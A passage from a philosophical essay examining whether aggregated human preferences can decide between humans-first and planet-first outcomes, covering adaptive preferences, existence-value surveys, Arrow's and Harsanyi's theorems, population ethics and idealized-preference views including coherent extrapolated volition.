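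Another of Dworkin's arguments counts more directly against the planet-first preference. A Nazi who wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied is relying on a political theory. Utilitarians hold that everyone's preferences deserve equal weight, so they must regard the Nazi's theory as false and cannot treat his preference as just another taste. Chang observes that this reasoning would also exclude preferences based on other non-utilitarian theories, including egalitarian ones. It would exclude the planet-first ranking too, if the person who holds it means that P is the right outcome and not just the one she likes.

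Chang doubts that counting views one rejects is contradictory. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, for instance, argue against judging policies by their fairness but are willing to count people's "tastes for fairness" like any other tastes. Chang admits that this makes the utilitarian partly a pollster, carrying out popular views that she thinks are false. Dworkin's solution avoids this problem, but it doesn't help settle the dispute between the planet-first person and someone who wants preferences to decide. It discards the planet-first person's ranking because that ranking conflicts with the preference standard, so it cannot also be evidence for that standard.

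### Preferences that circumstances have shaped

Some preferences are suspect because of how people came to have them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Like the fox, people with *adaptive preferences* adjust what they want to what they can get, without noticing. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in rural India who had apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government program encouraged them to question it. If we count only what people say they want, we give less to those who ask for less because they have long been deprived.

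Both sides can use this point. If some villagers near Chitwan accept the park, a humans-first person can suspect that they expect little because they are poor. If people in cities do not miss wild rivers, a planet-first person can reply that they never had a chance to want them. In *Moral Pluralism and the Environment*, Brennan (1992) discusses an idea of Bryan Norton's that supports the planet-first reply. Norton imagined a teenager who likes only popular music, has to sit through a classical concert, and comes to love Mozart. He thought natural places could also change what people want. People's preferences before such an experience cannot reflect this *transformative value*.

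To discount adaptive preferences, though, we need some idea of what people would have wanted in better circumstances, or what they ought to have. Nussbaum used a list of capabilities that everyone should be able to exercise, including living with concern for animals, plants and the world of nature. If a humans-first person uses this list to help the villagers, it also gives some support to the other side.

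The problem is worse for whole outcomes, because H and P would each shape the wants of the people who grew up in them. Parfit gives a small-scale example. He stays at home to read *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and never regrets it. If he had gone to the party, he would never have regretted that either. If we judge each choice by the preferences he has after making it, each evening was better than the other, which is impossible. Parfit's solution is to compare how strong his preference would have been in each case.

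So we could ask whether the children of H would be more pleased with H than the children of P would be with P. But a case from Heathwood casts doubt on this test. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them all. Accepting would satisfy more of your desires, but you might still refuse. A planet-first person can object in the same way to a future where humanity loses its wilderness and then stops missing it.

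If we add up satisfied desires, creating desires that are easy to satisfy also raises the total. Parfit imagines that someone makes you addicted to a drug that is neither pleasant nor painful, and gives you a lifetime's supply. Each morning you have a very strong desire for an injection, which you immediately satisfy. This raises the total, but your life does not seem to be going any better. Parfit therefore thinks it more plausible to count only *global* preferences, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. Without a restriction like this, H could win just because it gave people many small wants and the means to satisfy them.

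### The dilemma

If we exclude external preferences, those that are not about the person's own life, we have already sided with the humans-first person. This filter excludes her concern for strangers as well as the planet-first person's concern for the river. But the strangers also want food and health for themselves, and those preferences still count. The river has no preferences, so once we ignore what people want for it, it counts only so far as they can use or enjoy it. The filter therefore keeps most of what the humans-first person cares about and ignores the planet-first person's central value.

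Counting only personal preferences can also select an outcome that nobody wants. If everybody were a planet-first person, it would still select H, although everyone preferred P. This violates the *Pareto principle*, which says that if everybody prefers one outcome to another, it is the better one. Chang's solution is to give the Pareto principle priority over rules of fairness, so that the filter applies only when people's preferences conflict. That gives the right answer for the imaginary population, but people in the real dispute disagree, so the filter still applies there.

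If we include external preferences, P could win even though it leaves most people worse off. A humans-first person who proposed the standard because she cares how people fare would then no longer have that reason to support it.

Stabell's view suggests a compromise in which we count a wish about the planet only to the extent that its fulfillment benefits the person who has it. The planet-first person's ranking would then count only for as much as the satisfaction she gets from knowing that the rivers run free. But this ignores her judgment that the rivers matter more than a billion people, a judgment she doesn't base on how happy the rivers make her.

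Another reason to count external preferences is that people's judgments deserve respect even when they have nothing to gain. Counting them for this reason makes the method more like an election than a measurement of well-being. This position is coherent but needs its own defense.

One of these preference standards might be correct, but the dilemma shows that preferences alone cannot tell us which. People disagree about what to count as well as about H and P, and if we vote on which filter to use, we have to decide whether to count the voters' external preferences about that choice. We therefore need a reason for choosing one filter over another, such as Dworkin's appeal to equal respect. Step 6 assumes that no such reason succeeds, which the dilemma doesn't establish.

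### What people would pay for a place they will never see

Environmental economists generally count wishes about the planet, and they try to measure them in money. Brennan explains the usual distinctions. A rainforest has *use value* if people take timber from it, and *option value* if it may one day provide a medicine. It has *existence value* if people want it to exist regardless of any such use. Stabell reports that the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a framework coordinated by the United Nations Environment Programme, treats existence value as a matter of satisfying human preferences.

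The existence of a rainforest has no market price, so economists ask people what they would pay for it, a method called *contingent valuation*. In one study that Brennan describes, economists from the University of Wyoming showed people photographs of their surroundings with clearer and dirtier air, then asked how much extra they would pay on their electricity bills to keep visibility from dropping from one level to the next. Other researchers asked hunters what they would pay to maintain stocks of grizzly bears and bighorn sheep.

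The best-known study of this kind followed the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which polluted the coast of Alaska in 1989. Economists led by Richard Carson asked American households how they would vote on a plan to prevent another such spill if it meant paying a one-time tax of a stated amount. In their 1992 report to the State of Alaska, they estimated that the median household would pay $31, or about $2.8 billion for the country as a whole. Most of those households would never see the coast, but the small sums they would pay added up to a very large value placed on protecting it.

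A figure like this is good evidence that many people care about distant places, but weaker evidence of how much those places matter compared with people. What people will pay depends on how much money they have, so a hungry villager cannot bid much for grazing land, however badly she needs it. Thirty-one dollars is also far too little to distinguish someone who puts the planet first from someone who likes otters but would never put them before a human life.

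Some people refuse to answer such questions, or give answers that economists call *protest bids*. Brennan reports that Mark Sagoff, an American philosopher and critic of these surveys, found that many respondents did this. Some named sums they could not afford. When researchers asked how much compensation they would accept for a loss, some demanded an infinite amount.

Suppose that seventy people out of a hundred would each pay $20 and the other thirty refuse to answer. If researchers leave out the refusals, the average is $20. If they count the refusals as zero, it is $14. If they include a single demand for infinite compensation, the average demand is infinite. Economists commonly, and understandably, leave out these protest bids, but doing so may remove the people who think that nature should not have a price.

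Respondents may also protest because they think the polluter should pay or because they distrust the government with the money. The number of protests therefore shows only that some respondents reject the question. Researchers would have to ask them why to learn how many put the planet first.

Sagoff thought that protest bids reveal a mistake in the method. He distinguished the preferences people express as consumers, about what they want for themselves, from the judgments they make as citizens about what the community should do. In his example, a driver bribes a judge to keep her license, and later helps vote the judge out of office because she disapproves of corruption. Sagoff concluded that no single preference ranking covers both roles, and that economists who ask citizens for a price treat a judgment about public policy as a shopping decision.

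An economist can reply that the driver's choices fit a single ranking, in which she most wants to keep her license and also prefers honest judges to corrupt ones. The bribe and the vote were different choices with different consequences. An economist can add that people in the Alaska survey were asked how they would vote, which is a question for citizens. These replies show that a citizen's judgment can be *represented* as a preference. Sagoff could accept this and still say that a judgment needs reasons, and that a survey of what people would pay doesn't examine those reasons.

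Sagoff also thought there was a "logical problem" with existence value. If someone supports protecting a species for disinterested reasons, she expects no benefit, so economists have no benefit to measure. Stabell answers that a person's reason for having a preference is different from the effect of satisfying it. I can want a friend to do well for her sake and still be happier when she does. This removes the contradiction, but Sagoff is still partly right. A woman who pays $31 to protect a coast may get very little satisfaction from it, and we can't tell from her payment how much she gets.

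Stabell doubts that willingness to pay can capture such wishes, and suggests treating their strength as one consideration among several. Suppose a company wants to mine the deep sea for copper, which would help with renewable energy but might wipe out a species that nobody has any use for. Public institutions have some duty to promote human well-being and, he suggests, some duty to protect nature for its own sake. If people strongly want the species to exist, that is a further reason not to mine. This approach counts the planet-first person's wish without turning it into money, but she and the humans-first person will still weigh the duties differently.

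### The reasons behind a preference

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably act on human values, face the same difficulty about what to count. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that their field should stop treating preferences as basic. People construct preferences from reasons and values, and a ranking leaves most of these out. If we know only that someone ranks P above H, we can't tell whether she loves wild animals, hates cities or expects forests to prevent floods, so we have little basis for predicting what she would say about a new case. Some people may also have no complete ranking, because they cannot compare the values involved.

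Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn against confusing different kinds of preference. A person's *welfare preferences* concern what would be good for her. Her *all-things-considered preferences* include her moral views. Her *elicited preferences* are those she reports when asked, and they may be of either kind. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted stories. This is evidence that such a model would please them, but not that they think it would be good overall. The same confusion can easily arise when a survey asks people whether they would "prefer" H or P.

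Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate these standards. This is sensible for an assistant, whose job has limits. It helps less with H, M and P, because no existing role covers choosing how the whole world should turn out. The negotiators would also include planet-first and humans-first people, who already disagree about that choice.

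### Rejecting the standard altogether

Even if a preference standard counts the planet-first person's wish, she can say that it does so for the wrong reason. According to Heathwood, Parfit first used the stranger on the train to illustrate a desire for something to happen whether or not the desire lasts. Parfit wants the stranger to recover even if Parfit later forgets him. The planet-first person likewise wants the rivers to run free even if she and everyone else stop caring. She thinks P is better than H because of what P contains, and she would think so even if she were the only person who wanted it.

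This does not refute the preference standard, since people can reject a true theory. If one dissenter were enough to refute a standard, every standard would be refuted, including hers.

The planet-first person's dissent shows that the preference standard is itself a contested view about what makes outcomes right, not a neutral way to choose between such views. Harsanyi defended a version of the standard, but he thought reason could establish only conditional claims, such as what to do *if* you want to act in ways an impartially sympathetic observer would approve of. He did not think reason could show that everyone must want this. He also held that people can discuss morality rationally only if they already share some basic commitments, and the planet-first person may not share his.

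Anyone who wants preferences to decide therefore needs to give her an argument, perhaps that human beings are the ones who will have to live with the result. She might accept that as a reason to let people choose and still deny that their choice makes an outcome right. Similarly, a voter can accept an election result and still believe that the losing candidate was better.

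## Combining conflicting preferences into one ranking

Even if the planet-first person and the humans-first person agree to let preferences decide, and agree on which preferences to count, they still need a rule for combining many rankings of H, M and P into one. Mathematicians and economists have studied such rules since the eighteenth century. Several of their best-known results are impossibility theorems, which prove that no rule can have every feature we might want. These theorems seem to support step 6 of the argument, that nothing privileges one way of choosing among conflicting preferences.

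### Majorities that go in circles

One natural rule is to compare the outcomes two at a time and let the majority decide each comparison. Suppose there are three voters:

- **A** ranks H ≻ M ≻ P.
- **B** ranks M ≻ P ≻ H.
- **C** ranks P ≻ H ≻ M.

A majority prefers H to M (A and C), M to P (A and B), and P to H (B and C), so the group's preferences form a cycle even though each person's own ranking is consistent. Whichever outcome the group chooses, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered this problem in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) uses it to introduce the subject.

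Whoever sets the agenda can exploit the cycle. If the group votes on H against M and then on the winner against P, it chooses P. If it starts with M against P, it chooses H, and if it starts with P against H, it chooses M.

The cycle disappears if C ranks P ≻ M ≻ H instead. B and C then prefer M to H, and A and B prefer M to P, so M beats both H and P.

Ordered by how much wild nature they contain, the outcomes are H, M, P. After C's change, each person has a favorite point on this line and likes outcomes less the farther they are from it in either direction. Preferences like these are *single-peaked*. C's original ranking was not single-peaked, because C preferred both ends of the line to the middle. Morreau (2014) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that no order of the options makes all three rankings in such a cycle single-peaked. This is because someone with single-peaked preferences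 never ranks the middle option last, and in the cycle every outcome is somebody's last choice.

Duncan Black, a Scottish economist, proved in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along the same line, meaning that each voter likes options less the further they are from their favorite in either direction. The winner is the median voter's favorite, with voters ordered by where their favorites fall on the line.

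Black's condition is realistic when people agree that the question is how much wilderness to have, even if they disagree about the answer. Whole outcomes also differ in hunger, freedom and animal suffering, so people may not see them as points on one line. Discussion may help, since Christian List and colleagues found in a 2013 study, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to being single-peaked.

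Single-peaked preferences do not guarantee a compromise, though. If six of eleven voters are humans-first people, the median voter is one of them, so H wins. H wins even if those six think M is almost as good and the other five find H unbearable, because the votes record which outcome each person prefers but not how strongly.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the American economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule would do better. He listed conditions that a good rule might have to meet and asked which rules meet them, instead of testing rules one by one. In the table, f is a rule that turns a list of rankings, one from each person, into a combined ranking. "x ≻ᵢ y" means that person i ranks x above y, "x ≻ y" means that x is above y in the combined ranking, and "≽" allows ties.

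| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule works whatever rankings people have | f gives a result for every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) |
| Social ordering | The result is always a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | x ≽ y or y ≽ x; if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone ranks x above y, x comes out above y | If x ≻ᵢ y for every i, then x ≻ y |
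| Nondictatorship | Nobody's strict preferences prevail whatever the others want | There is no person k such that x ≻ₖ y always implies x ≻ y |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The order of x and y depends only on how people rank those two | If everyone ranks x and y the same way in two lists, f orders x and y the same way for both |

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least two people and more than two outcomes. Majority voting violates the social ordering condition because it can produce a cycle. Letting Graber decide everything violates only the nondictatorship condition.

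A third rule, the Borda count, fails independence. With three outcomes, it gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. Suppose three people rank H ≻ M ≻ P and two rank P ≻ M ≻ H. H gets 6 points, M gets 5 and P gets 4, so H wins. Suppose the two people who put P first change their ranking to M ≻ P ≻ H. M then beats H by 7 points to 6, even though nobody has changed how they rank M against H. Those two people therefore have a reason to pretend that M is their favorite, to avoid the outcome they like least.

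The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as surprising how little anyone has said in defense of the independence condition. Gerry Mackie, a political theorist, argued that supposedly irrelevant alternatives can be relevant. In the 2000 American presidential election, for example, what voters thought of Ralph Nader was arguably useful evidence about whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush. Iain McLean defended the condition, arguing that rules without it are open to gross manipulation, as in the example of the two planet-first voters.

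Another way out is to relax social ordering, so that strict preferences in the combined ranking must be consistent but ties need not be. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that the remaining conditions then imply an oligarchy, a group that gets its way whenever its members agree and in which each member can veto any strict ranking that goes against her own. If the group includes both a planet-first person and a humans-first person, H, M and P all tie, because these two disagree about every pair.

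A more basic objection is that humanity has to choose among H, M and P only once, with the preferences people actually have, whereas Arrow's independence condition compares a rule's results for different sets of preferences. The economist Ian Little argued in 1952 that if people's tastes changed, the new social ranking need not resemble the old one in any particular way. But later economists proved similar theorems for a single set of preferences, using a *neutrality* condition in place of independence. Neutrality requires a rule to treat two pairs of outcomes alike if people's preferences about them have the same pattern.

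The encyclopedia uses two cases to illustrate the problem with this kind of requirement. In the first, Peter is rich and Paul is poor, and we could give some of Peter's money to Paul. Paul wants this and Peter doesn't. In the second, Paul is rich and Peter is poor, but the transfer would still go from Peter to Paul, and again only Paul wants it. The rankings have the same pattern, so a neutral rule must approve both transfers or neither. Most of us would want to treat the two cases differently, perhaps because the money matters more to whoever is poor. To say that, we need to know how much each person gains or loses as well as how they rank the outcomes.

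### Harsanyi's theorem

Economists often measure the strength of a preference by the risks someone would take to satisfy it. Let a humans-first person's utility be 1 for H and 0 for P. Suppose she is indifferent between getting M for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of H and a 40% chance of P. Her utility for M is then 0.6, the average utility of the gamble. If her preferences among gambles are consistent in the way *expected utility theory* requires, numbers like these can represent them all.

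Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, used this idea to argue for adding utilities up. His theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences among gambles obey expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking of gambles, from better to worse, obeys it too.
3. If everybody finds one gamble at least as good as another, it is at least as good overall, and if somebody also strictly prefers it, it is better overall. This is a version of the Pareto principle.

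It follows that the overall value of an outcome x is a weighted sum of people's utilities:

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x), where every weight w is positive.

The proof works roughly as follows. By premise 3, if two gambles give each person the same expected utility, they are equally good overall, so overall value depends only on the list of people's expected utilities. If we toss a fair coin to choose between two gambles, each person's expected utility is the average of her expected utilities from the two gambles. By premise 2, the overall value is also the average of the two gambles' overall values. A weighted sum, possibly with a constant added, is the only kind of formula that always averages in this way.

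These premises are also open to objections. Greaves surveys several in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, including one against letting people's factual beliefs determine what is better overall. Suppose a planet-first person supports a risky technology because she expects it to bring about P, while a humans-first person supports it because he expects H. Both prefer taking the risk to accepting M. Their agreement is a poor reason to take it, since they cannot both be right about what will happen.

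Now take nine humans-first people, each with utilities of 1 for H, 0.6 for M and 0 for P, and one planet-first person with utilities of 0 for H, 0.5 for M and 1 for P. The total depends on how much we multiply the planet-first person's utilities by:

| Her utilities multiplied by | H | M | P | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5.9 | 1 | H |
| 10 | 9 | 10.4 | 10 | M |
| 20 | 9 | 15.4 | 20 | P |

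M overtakes H when the multiplier passes 7.2, and P overtakes M when it passes 10.8.

We cannot determine which multiplier to use from her preferences. She is indifferent between M and an even chance of H or P, so we can score H, M and P as 0, 0.5 and 1, or as 0, 10 and 20. Both sets of scores predict the same choices, including every choice between gambles. We can use either set to compare her preference for P over M with her preference for M over H, but not to compare either preference with anyone else's.

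For this reason, Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established at most a *weighted* utilitarianism. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) also derive a weighted utilitarian sum. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up individual utilities but does not set the weights, and in this example the weights determine which option wins.

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that utilities derived from gambles may not measure well-being even for one person. A humans-first person might value M at 0.6 partly because she dislikes risk. If her well-being under M is actually only 30% of the way from P to H, M's total falls to 7.7 when the multiplier is 10, and P wins. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so there may be no independent scale that Harsanyi got wrong. If she is right, this answers the objection, but it also means that his scale was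 partly a choice about how to use the word "well-being".

### Comparing one person's utilities with another's

Arrow doubted that it made sense to add one person's utility to another's. But people often compare how much different people would benefit from something, for instance when they give the last seat to whoever looks most tired, and there are several proposals for making such comparisons systematically.

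The easiest method is to give everybody the same range, with 1 for their favorite outcome and 0 for their least favorite. The ten people in the example already have this range, so the multiplier is 1 and H wins. This treats everyone alike in one sense, but it gives someone who barely cares about the choice as much influence as someone who cares a great deal.

The result also depends on which outcomes we include. Suppose we add X, in which humanity dies out and nature recovers. The planet-first person likes X as much as P, but the humans-first people give it −9 on their original scale. If we fit this wider range between 0 and 1, their utilities become 1 for H, 0.96 for M, 0.9 for P and 0 for X. The totals are now 9 for H, 9.14 for M, 9.1 for P and 1 for X. Adding X has therefore made M the winner, even though X itself comes last by a long way.

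Harsanyi instead imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of society and would have that person's tastes as well as circumstances. The observer can ask whether it would be worse to be the planet-first person in H or a humans-first person in P. This is a natural way to think about another person's situation, but two observers may disagree. Someone who thinks a ruined planet is the worst outcome will not fear the same positions as someone who most dreads hunger. The American philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, but he thought they would try to make the worst position as good as possible rather than maximize an average.

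Harsanyi thought the weights could have an objective basis if we knew enough facts about people. For example, psychology might show that two people with similar nervous systems and similar injuries are in about equal pain. This approach is promising for pain, but less so for the planet-first person's conviction about rivers, because that conviction isn't a report of how strongly she feels, and she might hold it calmly and still refuse to trade it for anything.

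We could also rely on considered judgment. Greaves quotes an imaginary conversation in which Sen says that his numbers for people's welfare reflect his own views about their levels and gaps. A doctor or a judge may be able to make good comparisons this way. But the planet-first person and the humans-first person would probably choose different weights.

Giving everyone equal weight does not avoid the difficulty. Some versions of Harsanyi's theorem add an *anonymity* condition, which requires that exchanging two people's utilities makes no overall difference. This is a sound principle of impartiality once everybody's utilities are on a common scale. Before that, "equal weights" could mean any row of the table, because multiplying someone's utilities by 20 and giving her a weight of 1 has the same effect as keeping her original utilities and giving her a weight of 20.

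### Who is in the sum

Even if we could compare people's utilities perfectly, we would still have to decide whether to include nonhumans. Suppose nineteen tigers each have utilities of 0 for H, 0.5 for M and 1 for P, on the same scale as the people. Adding them has the same effect as multiplying the planet-first person's utilities by 20, so P wins. *Other-centered ethics and Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, an essay defending this kind of summing, accepts that it gives a strong case for prioritizing animal welfare over human welfare in today's world. But including animals could also count against P. Many wild animals starve or are eaten soon after birth, and if their lives contain more suffering than pleasure, a world with more of them could have a lower total.

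An ecosystem is harder to include. A river has no preferences among gambles, so expected utility theory gives it no utility. We could assign it a number ourselves, but the number would reflect our own view of how much the river matters.

Harsanyi's third premise also conflicts with the planet-first person's central claim, that nature has value for its own sake. Suppose a coral reef could survive or die in some remote future, and nobody then alive will be affected or care. If everyone is indifferent, the premise makes the two outcomes equally good. A planet-first person who values the reef for its own sake thinks its survival is better, so she has to reject the premise. Harsanyi applied the premise to people's preferences, while Greaves applies it to what is better *for* each person. These two readings conflict for the imaginary population of planet-first people who would be better off in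 H.

The choice also affects who will exist. Greaves states Harsanyi's theorem for a fixed population, but H, the outcome that maximizes human welfare, might contain ten billion people and P two billion, most of them not yet born. Even the definition of H becomes ambiguous, since the outcome with the largest total welfare may not have the highest average.

Maximizing total welfare leads to what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of people with excellent lives, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) describes an even less attractive version. Suppose a billion people each have a welfare of 100. Total welfare would be higher if a billion people instead had terrible lives, at −100, and more than 200 billion others had lives barely worth living,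 at 1.

Maximizing the average has its own problem, which Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls the Sadistic Conclusion. Start with one person whose welfare is 100. Adding two people with a welfare of 1 lowers the average to 34, while adding one person with a welfare of −1 lowers it only to 49.5. So if the goal is to maximize the average, it would be better to create the one person whose life is bad for her than the two whose lives are worth living.

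Arrhenius's theorem of 2011 shows that no clever formula can avoid every problem of this kind. It has five conditions, which in simplified form are:

1. *Egalitarian dominance.* If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
2. *General non-extreme priority.* A slight gain for one person does not outweigh the loss when enough other people have lives barely worth living instead of excellent ones.
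3. *Non-elitism.* Making one well-off person slightly worse off can be at least as good overall, if it raises enough people from a lower level to her new one.
4. *Weak non-sadism.* For some number of people with sufficiently bad lives, adding them is no better than adding any number of people whose lives are worth living.
5. *Weak quality addition.* For any existing population, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

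Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations satisfies all five conditions. Maximizing the total violates the fifth, and maximizing the average violates the fourth. More information about how people's welfare compares helps with Arrow's theorem, but even complete information does not help here. The result also holds for rankings that leave some populations unranked.

The proof assumes that small steps connect any two levels of welfare. Some critics deny this because they think no number of slight improvements could turn a barely tolerable life into an excellent one. If they are right, a ranking can satisfy all five conditions, at least when nothing is uncertain. But philosophers have since proved similar theorems without this assumption for choices that involve risk, as every real choice does.

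Arrhenius concludes that we seem forced to say no moral theory can be justified. That goes too far, because conflicting beliefs show only that at least one of them is false. Someone could give up the fifth condition, for instance, and keep a consistent theory. Still, the theorem is a problem for a humans-first person who thought counting only people would make the right outcome easy to calculate.

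### Value judgments in every rule

Arrow described his conditions as "value judgments". Anyone who uses a rule for combining preferences has to decide which of his conditions to give up, and Harsanyi's approach requires further decisions about whom to include and how to weigh them. So no such rule is free of value judgments, and a humans-first person who proposes to add up what people want cannot present this as a purely technical way to settle the dispute.

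This doesn't mean that all rules are equally good. A rule that always chose H would choose it even if everyone preferred P, and people who disagree about H and P could still agree to reject that rule. Letting one person decide everything and using the Borda count each violate only one of Arrow's conditions, but hardly anyone thinks they are equally bad.

Someone who uses Arrow's theorem to defend step 6 also faces a difficulty. The theorem is worrying only if its conditions are reasonable, since violating an unreasonable condition is no defect. But if the conditions are reasonable, they give us grounds for criticizing some rules more than others.

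The theorems leave open whether there is a correct rule. A moral realist can believe that one set of weights is right, and even that the proofs help us find it by showing what we would give up under each alternative. But the proofs alone cannot establish which weights are right. Mongin (1994) quotes the philosopher John Broome on Harsanyi's theorem: "It would be remarkable if a formal argument could establish a moral theory."

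### Ranking only some of the outcomes

If we cannot justify a complete ranking, we might settle for a partial one, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. The most cautious version ranks one outcome above another only when everybody agrees. For the planet-first person and the humans-first person, this leaves H, M and P unranked against each other, but it would still rank all three above a world with neither people nor wildlife.

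Sen proposed in 1970 that we might be able to compare people's utilities roughly, even if not exactly. In the example of ten people, suppose everyone accepts that the planet-first person's multiplier is between 8 and 10. M then has the highest total at every value in the range, so nobody needs to know the exact figure. If the range is 5 to 12, we cannot rank any two of the three outcomes, because the order of each pair changes within that range.

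Economists have also suggested partial rankings for artificial intelligence. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) discuss how to make AI systems pursue the goals of society as a whole and not just those of their operators. They use a complete measure of social welfare as an ideal benchmark. Since nobody can achieve this ideal in practice, they propose giving AI systems the more limited instructions that a partial ranking of society's preferences can support.

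A partial ranking can settle more questions when people agree more. In the discussion below *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), a forum post about conflicting human values, one commenter argued that some improvements, such as curing cancer, would please almost everyone. The post's author doubted this, because many people believe that mortality is natural and good. He also noted that some groups, including eco-extremists, want humanity to die out. If a ranking requires everyone to agree, a single person with that view prevents it from placing any outcome with people in it above human extinction.

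Arrhenius raised a different doubt about partial rankings in 2000. He thought it would be strange for someone who cares only about welfare, and can compare people's welfare, to call two populations incomparable just because the theorems are awkward. He found incomparability much more plausible for someone who recognizes several kinds of value. A person who cares about both tigers and villagers, and has no rate of exchange between them, can therefore leave H and P unranked without being evasive. If she has to choose, though, she will need some other way to decide.

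## What people would want if informed and reflective

Arrow's conditions apply to whatever preferences people have, even hasty or ill-informed ones. Someone who still wants human preferences to settle the choice among H, M and P could appeal to better-informed and more carefully considered preferences. Perhaps planet-first and humans-first people disagree because each has looked closely at only part of the matter, and they would rank the outcomes alike if they knew more and thought longer. A person's *idealized preference* is what she would want with full information and sound reflection. Under step 5 of the argument, human preferences can stand in for an abstract method if they agree. If everyone's idealized preferences matched, they would meet that condition without a voting rule or a set of weights.

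### Five formulas

In 1952, the American philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that a moral claim is a claim about how an *ideal observer* would react. According to an online encyclopedia entry from EPFL, a Swiss university, this observer knows every nonmoral fact, can picture all of them, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal human being. Firth left moral facts out of her knowledge because the definition would be circular if she had to know what was good before reacting to it.

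Later philosophers replaced this impartial stranger with improved versions of ordinary people. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits John Stuart Mill with inspiring the approach. Mill thought that if a person fully acquainted with two things prefers one of them for itself, leaving moral considerations aside, that one is better for her. Richard Brandt, Peter Railton, David Lewis and Michael Smith developed the idea in different ways. In simplified form, the formulas are:

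| Philosopher | Formula |
|---|---|
| Firth (1952) | X is good if and only if any ideal observer would approve of X. |
| Brandt (1979) | X is good for a person if and only if she would want X after repeatedly and vividly confronting her desires with the relevant information. |
| Railton (1986) | X is good for a person if and only if a fully informed and rational version of her would want her actual self to want X. |
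| Lewis (1989) | X is good if and only if we would want to want X after imagining it as fully as possible. |
| Smith (1994) | X is good if and only if all fully rational people would want X. |

Railton's formula involves two selves because a fully informed person has different needs from an ignorant one. In his example, a traveler named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids and see a doctor, though someone who knew everything would not need a doctor himself.

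Lewis wrote "want to want" because people can have desires they would rather be without. An addict who wants a drug but wishes he didn't does not value it in Lewis's sense.

Brandt's and Railton's formulas define what is good *for* a person, so they don't directly rank whole outcomes. The other three formulas apply to outcomes, but Firth's and Smith's require unanimity. If one ideal observer favored P over H and another favored H over P, neither outcome would be better than the other, because the observers would not all favor the same one. Lewis's formula depends on who "we" are, and he allowed that different populations might have different values.

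Smith thought that agreement among fully rational people was part of what we mean when we say there is a reason to do something. Fully rational people, on his view, have all the relevant true beliefs and no relevant false ones, and have worked their desires into a coherent and unified set. He expected them to converge because past moral arguments had ended in agreement. But he accepted that if they would not converge, there are no reasons of the kind we think we have. Street's ideally coherent eccentrics, such as the man who is calmly indifferent to Tuesdays, are counterexamples to his prediction if they are possible.

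### Coherent extrapolated volition

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, used the same idea to answer a practical question, which is what goal to give an AI system powerful enough to reshape the world. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed roughly this:

- An AI should bring about X if and only if humanity would coherently want X if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together.

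In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so handing him box A would be a poor way to help him. A harder case is Fred's wish to kill Steve. Fred says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, and he sincerely believes hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would leave this wish out, because Fred would disown it if he became more like the person he hopes to be. Harsanyi would discard any ranking that came from hatred of people, but Yudkowsky would discard it only if the person would disown the hatred.

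Yudkowsky described three ways in which a person's extrapolated wishes can be a poor guide: they may be unpredictable (*spread*), contradict each other (*muddle*), or be so far from what she wants now that she could not understand them (*distance*). He also did not assume that everyone would agree, and he required more agreement for steering humanity toward a particular future than for keeping it away from one. For example, if our remote descendants would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, he thought this might justify stopping people from destroying all the cheesecake, but not filling everyone's life with it.

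Under this approach, a strong and settled preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak and muddled one held by 60%, so a majority might not get its way. If planet-first and humans-first people both still held their rankings firmly after extrapolation, each group might be able to block the outcome it liked least. The AI might then prevent both H and P without having a mandate to bring about M. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted the system to stop, visibly and safely, instead of guessing.

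His proposal therefore holds up better than Smith's if people's preferences don't converge. But it needs rules about how much a strong preference counts and how much easier it should be to block an outcome than to choose one. These are value judgments of the same kind as Arrow's conditions, and people could reject them for similar reasons.

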